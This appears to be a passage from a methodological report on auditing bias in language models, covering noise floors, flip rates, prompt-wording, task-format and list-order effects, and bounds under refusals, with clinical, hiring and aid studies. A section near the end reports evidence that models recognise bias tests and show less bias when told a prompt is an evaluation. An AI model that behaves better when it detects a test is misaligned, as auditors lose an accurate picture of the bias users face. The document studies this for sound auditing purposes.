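A third measure is an interval that accounts for repeated use of the same cases. Ten runs of 16 cases produce 160 answers, but these contain less information than single runs of 160 different cases, because one unusual case affects ten answers. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole cases. The auditor draws 16 cases at random from the original 16, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the score from all the runs of the drawn cases. The auditor repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

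For one model, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared 4,320 pairs of runs from 16 cases and found that 8.7% differed. Their cluster bootstrap gave an interval of 5.6% to 11.7%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval of about 7.8% to 9.5%, which is far too narrow.

### Expected disagreement

For independent runs, the expected disagreement follows from the selection frequencies. The chance that two runs both choose applicant A is A's selection frequency squared, and the same holds for every other option. Adding the squares gives the chance that the runs agree, so:

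expected disagreement = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

In the 200-run tally, the runs that chose an applicant split 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% among the four. Two such runs would disagree 65.5% of the time, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. Counting refusal as a fifth answer raises the figure to 73.9%, so an audit should state which version it uses.

High disagreement between runs isn't necessarily a fault. A model that chose each of the four applicants equally often would satisfy the equal-shares baseline, but its choices would differ between two runs 75% of the time, the maximum for four options. A model that always chose A would have a noise floor of zero but would fail that baseline.

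With two options, chosen with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the formula simplifies to 2*p*(1 − *p*). Disagreement is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when *p* is 0.9 and about 2% when *p* is 0.99.

With few runs, counting the pairs that differ is more accurate than putting observed frequencies into the formula. If five runs split three to two, six of the ten pairs differ, which is 60%, but the formula gives 48% because it also compares each run with itself.

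An auditor also has to calculate disagreement separately for each case before averaging. If a model approves half of all loan applications, but always the same half, its noise floor is zero. Putting the overall approval rate of 50% into the formula would wrongly give 50%.

### What a real group difference adds

Suppose the model approves a loan with probability *p* for group X and *q* for group Y. In one run of each version, the answers differ if the model approves only X or only Y:

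flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

The average of the two groups' noise floors is:

average floor = [2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)]/2 = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, so:

flip rate − average floor = (*p* − *q*)²

If *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the noise floors are 18% for X and 32% for Y, which average 25%. The flip rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The true gap of ten percentage points raises the flip rate only one point above that average. A gap of 30 points would raise it by nine.

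The auditor needs the floor for both groups. The flip rate of 26% is eight points above X's floor but six points below Y's, so using Y's floor alone could suggest that there is no bias.

With more than two options, the excess over the noise floor is half the sum of the squared differences between the groups' selection frequencies, so small differences still add very little to it. A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment, because the gap between the groups could still be large enough to matter.

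### Detecting small gaps

The signed gap detects small differences much better than the flip rate because it isn't squared. In the example, its expected value is the full ten points, and an auditor would need about 200 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting the one-point excess in the flip rate would take about 15,000 pairs, even if the auditor knew the floor exactly.

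Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits with one run per group for each case, then applied McNemar's test. In one scenario, changing the group raised the probability of a decision by up to ten points in every case. In another, it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the rest. The table gives the share of simulated audits in which the test found a significant difference.

| Cases | No group effect | Same direction in every case | Opposite directions |
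|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test works well if the effect always goes in the same direction, but it almost never detects effects that cancel out across cases. To detect those, the auditor has to run each case many times for both groups and estimate the gap for each case separately.

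Matching the seeds can help further. As a simplification, suppose that one random number between 0 and 1 decides each answer, and the model approves the loan if the number is below its approval probability. With matched seeds, both versions get the same number. The model approves both if the number is below 0.8, rejects both if it is above 0.9, and approves only X if it is in between. The flip rate falls from 26% to 10%, every flip favours X, and about 70 pairs would be enough to detect the gap.

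Matching seeds helps less in real models. Young and Matthews compared flip rates between patient identities on matched and unmatched seeds. The matched rate was typically 89% of the unmatched one, though it was only 18% for Qwen3.8 27B with its reasoning mode off. Half of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit, including every one with reasoning on or set to high effort. Long reasoning may give the responses to two versions of a prompt more chances to diverge, after which the same random numbers apply to different text.

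Auditors also have to measure the noise floor and the flip rate in the same way. When Young and Matthews stated race and sex outright, Ministral 3 14B's pain ratings differed in 5.2% of comparisons between identities on matched seeds, while its noise floor, measured between different seeds, was 35.4%. With different seeds, the flip rate between identities was 34.5%, almost the same as the floor, so the lower matched-seed rate does not show that changing the patient made the model more consistent.

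### The noise floor of a clinical agent

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors for a simulated clinical agent, a program that handles a patient in several steps, rating urgency, ordering tests, receiving the results, deciding on admission and intensive care, prescribing pain relief and arranging follow-up. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing the patient's description, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. The 8.7% figure above comes from this test, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model.

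The floor ranged from 2.2% (moving a patient to intensive care) to 17.9% (advising caution with controlled drugs). The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, which may explain some of the inconsistency. These differences make a single average misleading. A 15% flip rate between groups would look high beside the 8.7% average, but it would be below the floor for caution with controlled drugs.

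Most of the disagreement came from a few difficult decisions. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same outcome in all ten runs.

The researchers then tested five more models on the same cases, using each model's default settings.

| Model | Noise floor | 95% interval | Least consistent decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0.4% to 5.5% | Caution with controlled drugs |
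| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | 3.7% to 9.6% | Caution with controlled drugs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.6% to 11.7% | Caution with controlled drugs |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 6.8% to 12.6% | High urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 18.1% to 24.8% | High urgency |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 19.4% to 28.4% | Referral |

The lowest and highest noise floors belong to the two smallest models of known size, so size doesn't predict the floor well. Default settings may account for some of the differences. The researchers couldn't confirm which Claude models had answered, because they relied on names reported by the software that made the requests. An auditor can't safely reuse a noise floor measured on another model, or on the same model at other settings.

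Taking the majority decision from five runs cut Claude Haiku's noise floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. The 5.3% figure applies to a system that takes a majority vote, and would be misleading for one that queries the model once.

A pilot study by the same team, with four cases and one run of each version, shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed six of 24 decisions, while repeating the original patient description changed five. The researchers then found that they had added wording to the original prompt at the prescribing step, after the model declined the first request. Because the supposedly identical prompts had differed, the researchers drew no conclusion about bias.

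### Young and Matthews's pain audit

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician wrote for the Q-Pain dataset. They compared pain ratings and opioid decisions for seven patient identities with those for a White man.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for all tests in the study. Six remained significant under a separate correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest differences were 0.17 points in ratings on the ten-point pain scale and about ten percentage points in the rate of offering an opioid.

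Flip rates between identities were close to the noise floor, exceeding it by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2 when seeds differed. By the squared-gap formula, an excess of 0.5 points on a yes-or-no decision could come from a gap of about seven percentage points in every case. The signed gaps are more informative, and they were small for pain ratings. All 238 Q-Pain comparisons ruled out an average rating difference of more than half a point.

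The audit couldn't rule out larger bias in opioid decisions. With the six original cases, differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible. Six cases were also too few to show a significant difference after correction for seven comparisons, because a test that treats each case as one observation can't produce a p-value below 0.031 with only six.

The 50 Q-Pain cases narrowed the range, but nine of 238 comparisons for offering an opioid, and 16 for the high dose, still couldn't rule out a gap of ten points. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other group could be offered one much more often. The study used short, structured answers, so it can't rule out bias in longer medical notes or free-text advice.

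Differences between models were much larger. The White man received the high dose in 6% of Gemma 3 12B's responses and 93% of Llama 3.2 3B's. The patient description was the same in both cases, so this gap isn't evidence of racial or sex bias. However, a patient's treatment could depend heavily on which model a hospital chose, and results for one configuration may not apply to another.

Low variability can also make a test uninformative. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time instead of assessing the pain, so their answers showed no variation and no group differences. Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating from the main study.

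Repeated runs also do not remove effects specific to a particular name. When names indicated identity, Gemma rated every other group's pain slightly higher than the White man's. Most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, while ratings for Todd Walsh were close to those for everyone else.

### Clinical flip rates without a noise floor

Earlier clinical audits often reported flip rates without measuring how much the answers changed when the same prompt was rerun. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 cases based on real hospital records. Five models rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale at temperature zero. The flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%.

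The researchers decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance. They measured a noise floor for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, by running 500 cases twice. The noise floor was 0.4%, but they used a different hosting service from the main test.

The study also offers a rough check on the other models. The researchers removed the name, age and gender from every prompt, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. The remaining flip rates therefore look like noise floors, although the researchers didn't present them that way. The last column compares flips that gave the woman a less urgent rating with those that gave the man a less urgent rating.

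| Model | Flip rate, gender and name swapped | Flip rate, identity removed | Less urgent for woman : less urgent for man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 : 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 : 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 : 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 : 1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 : 1 |

Gemini's 11.7% is much harder to attribute to chance than Nemotron's 43.8%, because Nemotron appears to have been even less consistent when the prompt didn't mention identity.

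DeepSeek illustrates the squared-gap problem. Its flip rate barely changed when the researchers removed the identity, yet more than two thirds of the flips in the main test gave the woman the less urgent rating. The signed gap was about 4.4 points against women. A gap of that size in every case would raise the flip rate by only about 0.2 points.

These substitute floors are imperfect. Removing a patient's age changes the medical question, so it may also change how consistently a model answers. In a follow-up that kept the age but removed the name and gender, DeepSeek's flips still went against women by 1.25 to 1. If that wasn't chance, the prompts may have retained some trace of gender, or the two versions may have run under different conditions.

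Flip rates from other studies are hard to interpret for the same reason. Purkayastha and colleagues, cited in Young and Matthews's pain paper, found that adding a demographic phrase changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' clinical test, a 20% flip rate would have been eight times Qwen3 4B's noise floor but below Phi-3 Mini's. The hiring audit in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) hasn't yet included repeated trials. Its authors consider them necessary before anyone relies on the results externally, including for legal purposes.

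Stable overall results aren't enough to establish a noise floor, because individual decisions can still change between runs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes how Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Omar's team also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. A model could pass that check by admitting 50 of 100 patients every time, even if it chose different patients in each run. The missing floor matters less for the study's main findings, which are signed gaps between groups. Some of these gaps were very large. For example, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups.

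## Wording, task format and list order

A fixed prompt keeps differences in wording from distorting a comparison between groups, but the score then describes only that prompt. Repeating the prompt shows only how much the score varies by chance, so it can't reveal whether an equivalent question would have given a different score. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that even the ranking of models by bias changed with the prompt. Later audits have measured how much scores depend on the wording, the task format and the order of a list.

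### Rewording the question

*BiAxisBias* tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 statements that express stereotypes in ten categories, such as age, religion and disability. It put each statement into 401 templates, which produced 641,600 responses across the eight models. One template was a plain question about whether the model agreed. The other 400 covered 20 conditions: five tasks, five roles for the model to play (such as a sociologist), five sources for the belief (such as the media) and five tones (such as indignant). A model's bias score is the share of its choices that match the stereotype.

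In a separate test, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The temperature was zero and the models had to choose yes or no. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer was not the same for all five wordings.

Some of those answers would have changed without any rewording, and a change is more likely over five attempts than over two or three. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 320 of the combinations and compared three wordings with three runs of an identical prompt. Averaged over every possible set of three wordings, answers changed in 10.5% of cases with rewording, compared with 6.3% when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording therefore accounts for only about four percentage points.

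Even those four points are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 1.0 to 7.5 points if all 320 combinations are treated as independent, but they come from only eight models, and allowing for this widens the interval to −0.5 to 9.0. For at least one model, repeating the same prompt changed more answers than rewording it did.

Changes in individual answers can also change the overall score. Across the five wordings, each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. The ranking was more stable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest bias score under every wording, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved between third and sixth place.

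### Changing the task

The researchers also converted the 200 statements into four kinds of task, three of them modelled on older bias tests.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| CLEAR style | Complete a sentence or choose between two people in a scenario |
| BBQ style | Answer a question about a scenario, with the "unknown" option removed |
| StereoSet style | Pick the more coherent continuation |
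| CrowS style | Pick the more natural sentence |

Nine of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models swapped order at least once between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash chose the stereotyped answer 13 points less often than Qwen Plus in the CLEAR-style task but 17 points more often in the CrowS-style one. In five of the nine pairs, the differences in both directions were too large to attribute to chance, but some of the other pairs were close to ties. Reviewers checked 200 of the converted items and found critical errors in 17, but all nine pairs still swapped order after the researchers removed those 17.

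An audit that uses only one task can favour a model that does worst on others. Of eight models, gpt-oss-20b looked the least biased when asked directly whether it agreed with a stereotype. But it had the highest average bias score across 18 of the other conditions, at 26%, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In a small pilot, three models rejected five stereotypes all 15 times when asked directly whether they agreed, but picked the stereotyped option 14 times out of 15 when they had to choose between two people in a scenario. The researchers selected those five stereotypes because the two tasks had already given different answers, so the proportions don't generalise. Picking the likelier person in a story is also different from endorsing a belief, and none of the study's 200 two-person prompts asked for the model's opinion.

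### One template or many

Most auditors can collect only a limited number of responses, so they have to decide how to allocate them. *BiAxisBias* tested this with the responses it had already collected. The researchers averaged each model's answers over the 360 templates in the 18 conditions that gave a clear choice. They then simulated 10,000 small audits of each kind, with 200 responses per model, and measured how far each audit's score was from that full average.

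| How the audit spent its 200 responses | Average error | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random mix of templates and statements | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over the 18 conditions | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

The full-matrix scores average 14%, so an error of 10.63 points could make a model look almost free of bias or nearly twice as biased as it is. The error from random sampling is about what chance alone would produce. With a true rate of 14%, the standard error for a sample of 200 answers is √(0.14 × 0.86/200), or about 2.5 points, and the average absolute error is about 80% of that, or 2 points.

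An audit with one template also has the error that comes from the template itself. Roughly:

variance of the error = template variance/number of templates + answer variance/number of answers

Adding statements or repeated runs shrinks only the second term, which is why covering more conditions helps so much without any extra responses. With the total still at 200 responses, the average error fell to 6.28 points with four conditions and 3.80 with nine. Spreading the sample evenly over the conditions was barely more accurate than sampling at random, so an auditor can get most of the benefit without an elaborate design.

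The comparison favours breadth partly because the random sample comes from the same matrix whose average is the target. It doesn't test whether a broad audit predicts answers to new kinds of prompt. The researchers also chose the 18 conditions, five of which have the model play a professional role such as a policy maker or military expert, and weighted them equally. They describe the result as a declared reference, not a true level of bias. Other conditions, or weights based on how often people use each one, would give different scores. If a company always uses the same prompt, the score for that prompt is more relevant than an average over 360 others.

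### The choice and the explanation

When an audit asks for both a choice and a reason, only one of them may reflect a stereotype. *BiAxisBias* collected 8,000 responses that were required to include both. A fixed rule coded whether the choice matched the stereotype, and three language models coded whether the explanation endorsed it. The two codes differed in 34.2% of the 7,959 responses where both were valid. This total was made up of the 31.2% with a stereotyped choice and an explanation that didn't endorse it, and the 3.0% with the reverse.

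In one case, gpt-oss-20b had to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology. It chose "man" and explained that the sentence was a common but inaccurate stereotype. A model can complete a familiar stereotype while rejecting it, so the choice doesn't prove that gpt-oss-20b holds the stereotype behind a polite explanation. The explanation doesn't prove that the model rejects the stereotype either, because it may not describe what produced the choice.

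Some of the disagreement also comes from the coding. One item used a supposed stereotype that young people are too frail for real challenges. The model chose "elderly" and its explanation endorsed that claim, so the rule coded the choice as unbiased and the judges coded the explanation as biased. On a deliberately difficult sample, the automatic codes matched the final human labels for 95% of choices but only 76% of explanations. The 34.2% therefore measures how much a result can depend on which part of the response the auditor scores. It can't show which part is more accurate or whether combining them would be better.

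### List order

The advantage of being listed first can be larger than the bias being measured. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Over about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. All but one of the models significantly favoured the first-listed candidate. Labels also had an effect, with the models choosing "Candidate A" over "Candidate B" 52.3% of the time when these labels replaced the names.

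In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on CVs and on wall colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. An auditor therefore can't use the order effect measured on strong CVs to correct results for weak ones.

Swapping the order and averaging can also hide a preference. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2 to an option's value. At temperature zero, whichever option comes first wins, so each wins half the time and the model appears indifferent. If a higher temperature randomly raises or lowers the first option's value by up to 0.4, B wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second. Its overall rate of 62.5% reveals the preference.

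Real models behaved in much the same way. At temperature zero, the three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colours. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and colour pair showed a significant preference for one colour. An audit that swaps the order only at temperature zero could therefore report equal treatment by a model that prefers one group.

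*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that models' picks moved further towards the start as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The test questions had right answers, but a recruiter who puts dozens of CVs into one prompt could face the same effect.

### Rating against ranking

Rozado also had the models rate each CV on its own. The women's ratings were higher by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model had a significant gap. A forced choice can magnify a small lead because it records only who came out ahead, not by how much. If a model always rated the woman 7.01 and the man 7.00, she would win every comparison despite the trivial gap in ratings.

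In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that changing the task format can also reverse a gap. Lukk gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, in which only the claimants' names indicated race and gender. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them. The table compares each group with White claimants.

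| Group | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 positions lower (interval includes zero) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 positions lower |

Only the Asian results are statistically significant in both directions. The effects are also small, since 0.067 positions equals dropping one place in about one list in 15. The reason for needing money mattered far more. When the models divided the $10,000, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it.

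Results on the money task also depended on how obvious the comparison was. In prompts Lukk calls transparent, every claimant had the same story and only the names differed. The median model split the money equally in all of these. In disguised prompts, the claimants had different stories, which Lukk rotated among the groups so that no group had better stories overall. The median model then split the money equally in only 2% of the prompts that compared races. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because these averages ignore which group received more, and amounts vary more when the stories differ.

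Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise a test, they may be responding to prompts that resemble bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical needs equally. The last is the most charitable, but it doesn't explain the gaps that appear when the comparison is less obvious.

### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each field had 12 applications, and each application appeared under 40 names, with nothing else changed. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time.

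Three fields, three formats and four group comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and women against men) gave 36 planned contrasts. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants'. This difference was about half of Lukk's figure, and its 95% interval only just excluded zero before correction.

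A null result could simply mean that the audit was too weak to find anything. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 (roughly half a place in the list) and 0.19 of a planted 0.25. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the intervals included zero. The audit can therefore find large effects, but not ones as small as Lukk's.

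Their equivalence bounds are stronger evidence. An equivalence test rules out an effect of a stated size, here Lukk's 0.090 rating points or 0.067 ranking positions, if the whole 90% interval lies within that distance of zero. For Black applicants in hiring, the ratings ruled out a gap above 0.084 points, just inside the limit. The original ranking sample was too small, so the researchers added 600 lists and could then rule out a gap above 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to add the lists after seeing the first estimate. The lending and triage rankings weren't precise enough to rule out an effect of 0.067 positions.

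The ranking bound also covers only Black applicants, whereas Lukk found a clear ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. For Asian job applicants, the interval for the difference between rating and ranking runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, easily wide enough to contain a reversal as small as the one in the aid study. The results show no sign that the reversal is general, but they don't rule it out for Asian people, the group in which it was clearest.

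Permitting ties may explain part of the difference between the studies. Lukk required the models to rank candidates in order and treated ties as invalid, while Vohra and Ravikiran told the models that ties were acceptable. A model that must order equal candidates might do so by list position or by a faint preference for a group. Lukk found that including the invalid ties changed the race estimates by at most 0.002 positions, but this check can't show how often the models would have tied if the prompt had allowed it.

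When allowed to tie candidates, the five models did so in every transparent list but in none of the disguised ones. Lukk's Asian penalty was, if anything, slightly larger in the disguised lists (0.075 positions, against 0.050 in transparent ones), so ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the aid requests on their own models, their estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, though both intervals included zero. Something about the aid requests may therefore affect the results.

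The clearest effect in the new rankings came from list order. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions on average (interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in nine. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest group difference. But the interval for the difference between these two figures includes zero, so the data don't establish that order matters more than group.

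Rewording the instructions changed the racial gap by about 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. It had at first seemed to create a penalty of 0.32 standard deviations against Black applicants, because a mistake in the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. The small change is compatible with the larger wording effects in *BiAxisBias*, because a new wording can raise or lower a model's answers for everyone, and subtracting one matched group from another removes any shift they share.

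A null result for names also doesn't rule out bias from fuller descriptions of a person. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés with added names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. The models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in both of the recruiter roles they played. Their job recommendations differed much less, though they recommended management slightly more often for men.

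The descriptions account for part of the salary gap. In a smaller test with four models, Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions for men and women. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role, while male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight.

### Whether models recognise an audit

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether models can identify a request as an audit. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. One version of the question listed possible answers, including a test of fairness, and the other was open-ended. The table gives the share of ranking requests that the models described as a fairness or bias test.

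| Ranking request | From a list | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |

The 74% in the last row are false positives, since those requests didn't compare races. Offering "fairness test" as an answer evidently leads models to choose it. The open question avoids this, but the researchers scored the answers with a keyword rule they hadn't checked against human judgement. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found a related problem: a question that detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

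The hobby requests are also relevant to the equal splits in the aid study. Lukk argued that models split money equally only when people differ in race or gender, because they divided it unequally when only the cause of need differed. But a cause of need, unlike a hobby, is arguably a reason to treat people differently. In the later study, models tied candidates who differed only in a hobby as consistently as those who differed in race. They also called both kinds of request a fairness test, so it's unclear whether they tied the candidates because they recognised the test or because the applications were otherwise identical.

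An experiment in *Value Leakage* gives more direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's answers. Adding a line to each prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation reduced measured bias in almost all the models. An audit that is easy to recognise as a test, such as KillBench with its four otherwise identical people, could therefore understate the bias that users encounter. The reduction also suggests that the models weren't already treating the ordinary prompt as a test, because if they had been, the added line would have made little difference.

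## Where the scores agree and where they conflict

Two scores may agree because they reflect the same behaviour in a model, or because the auditor calculated both from the same counts, so one largely determines the other. In the second case, the extra score adds no evidence. Scores can also conflict on the same answers, and the conflict often reveals something that neither score shows alone.

### Three scores from one set of answers

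Xu and colleagues, who wrote the snowy-night dilemma, calculated three scores from the same answers. They gave nine models four dilemmas. Some were protective, where the chosen person gets help such as a lift home, and others were harmful, where being chosen is bad for that person. The people differed in one of seven attributes (age, gender, dress, colour, race, looks or disability) or in two at once, which made 28 attribute groups. Each model answered each dilemma 50 times per group, in five rounds of ten, giving 50,400 answers in all.

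| Name in the paper | Calculation | Closest standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised frequency | Times the model chose an option, divided by times it chose any option | Selection frequency |
| Ethical sensitivity | 1 − (choices in a round/10), averaged over the rounds | Refusal rate |
| Ethical stability | Standard deviation of the normalised frequencies | Run-to-run variability, probably |

In the protective dilemmas, models tended to choose people described as "Modest" (in dress), "Black", "Good-looking" or "Disabled", and to pass over "Luxury", "Yellow", "Unpleasant-looking" and "Non-disabled". The results were less consistent in the harmful dilemmas. In one, models mostly targeted "Luxury" and 70-year-olds, and in another, "Modest" and eight-year-olds.

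List order might explain much of this pattern. In the paper's list of attributes, "Modest", "Black" and "Good-looking" each come first in their category, while "Luxury", "Yellow" and "Unpleasant-looking" each come last. The two main targets in one harmful dilemma both come last in their categories, and the two in the other both come first. If the prompts kept that order, the models may have been choosing options by their position instead of by the attributes they described. Disability doesn't fit this explanation in the protective dilemmas, because models preferred "Disabled", the second of two options. Shuffling the options would help show whether position or attributes drove the choices.

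An answer counts towards "ethical sensitivity" when the model doesn't choose any of the people listed, for example by offering the lift to whoever needs it most. The score was highest for gender, colour and race, lower for age, dress and looks, and higher in harmful dilemmas than in protective ones. These findings are useful for seeing when models avoid choosing, but the name is misleading because the score doesn't measure how much answers change between groups. A model that never chooses anyone gets the maximum score of 1, although its answers don't depend on the group, while a model that always gives the White person the lift scores 0.

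Xu and colleagues also found that this score varied less between attributes when people differed in two attributes at once. This is partly because gender's score in the two-attribute prompts is an average over the six groups that pair gender with another attribute, so it includes the effects of those attributes. Suppose models avoid choosing 60% of the time when people differ only in gender and 10% of the time when they differ only in any one of the other six attributes, and each pairing produces the average of its two rates. Gender's score would fall to 35% and the others would rise to about 14%, with no change in how the models respond to gender.

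### What "ethical stability" measures

Xu and colleagues don't state outright whether the standard deviation in "ethical stability" is calculated across the five rounds, which would measure run-to-run variability, or across the attributes in a group, which would measure skew. Their formula suggests the rounds, because it calculates a standard deviation for each attribute and then adds these together. A single attribute has more than one frequency only because there were several rounds.

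The two readings give opposite verdicts on the same model. The table shows a group with three options.

| Model's behaviour | Standard deviation across rounds | Standard deviation across attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the same person | 0 | 0.47 |
| Chooses at random, with equal probability | About 0.15 | About 0.07 |

The 0.47 is the standard deviation of the frequencies 1, 0 and 0. The 0.15 is √(⅓ × ⅔/10), the standard deviation that chance alone produces in a share of one third over ten answers. The 0.07 comes from the same calculation for all 50 answers.

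Xu and colleagues take the generally low standard deviations as a sign that the method is reliable. If these were calculated across rounds, low values mean only that another round would probably give similar frequencies. A strongly biased model gets a low value because of its bias.

The number of options also affects how much each option's share varies by chance. Two attributes with three options each make nine combinations, and a share of one ninth varies by only about 0.10. If the paper's "normalised" total is an average over the options, models would look more stable on two-attribute prompts, as Xu and colleagues found, even if their behaviour was just as random.

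### Skew and consistency

When an auditor repeats one prompt many times, skew and run-to-run disagreement are the same quantity in two forms. The chi-square statistic against equal shares can be rewritten as:

chi-square = *C* × (*k* − 1 − *k* × *D*)

Here *C* is the number of choices, *k* is the number of options and *D* is the expected disagreement between two runs. The 200-run tally had 160 choices, four options and an expected disagreement of 65.5%, which gives 160 × (3 − 2.62), or 60.8, the chi-square value calculated earlier. A model that always picks the same option is therefore as skewed as possible and also perfectly stable. An auditor who reports both heavy skew and high consistency on one prompt is reporting the same result in two forms.

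The two scores can conflict when an audit uses several prompts. A model that always picks the first-listed applicant shows no skew if the auditor balances the order, yet it gives the same answer every time the auditor repeats a prompt. A model can produce the same pattern if it has a firm favourite on each prompt but the favourite varies between prompts.

Refusals make both scores less reliable because they leave fewer choices to count. When a model makes ten choices in a round, chance moves a share of one third by about 15 percentage points. When it refuses eight times, the shares come from only two choices, so they can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and chance moves them by about 33 points. When it refuses all ten times, it has no selection frequency. This could partly explain why open-source models, whose files anyone can download, looked more stable than closed ones in the dilemma study when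 people differed in one attribute. The open-source models also avoided choosing less often in the protective dilemmas.

Averaging across rounds can also distort the selection frequency. Suppose a model picks the Asian person in three of ten choices in one round, and in the only choice of the next. The average of the two frequencies is 65%, but the model picked the Asian person in four of 11 choices, or 36%. Adding up the counts before dividing avoids this problem.

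### Bounds when a model refuses

A's selection frequency of 50% in the 200-run tally leaves open what the model would have chosen in the 40 runs it refused. If none of them would have gone to A, A's share of all 200 runs would be 40%. If all of them would have, it would be 60%. The general formulas are:

lower bound = times chosen/all runs

upper bound = (times chosen + refusals)/all runs

The distance between the bounds equals the refusal rate. More runs don't narrow it, because it comes from missing information, not chance. Allowing for chance as well widens A's range to about 33% to 67%.

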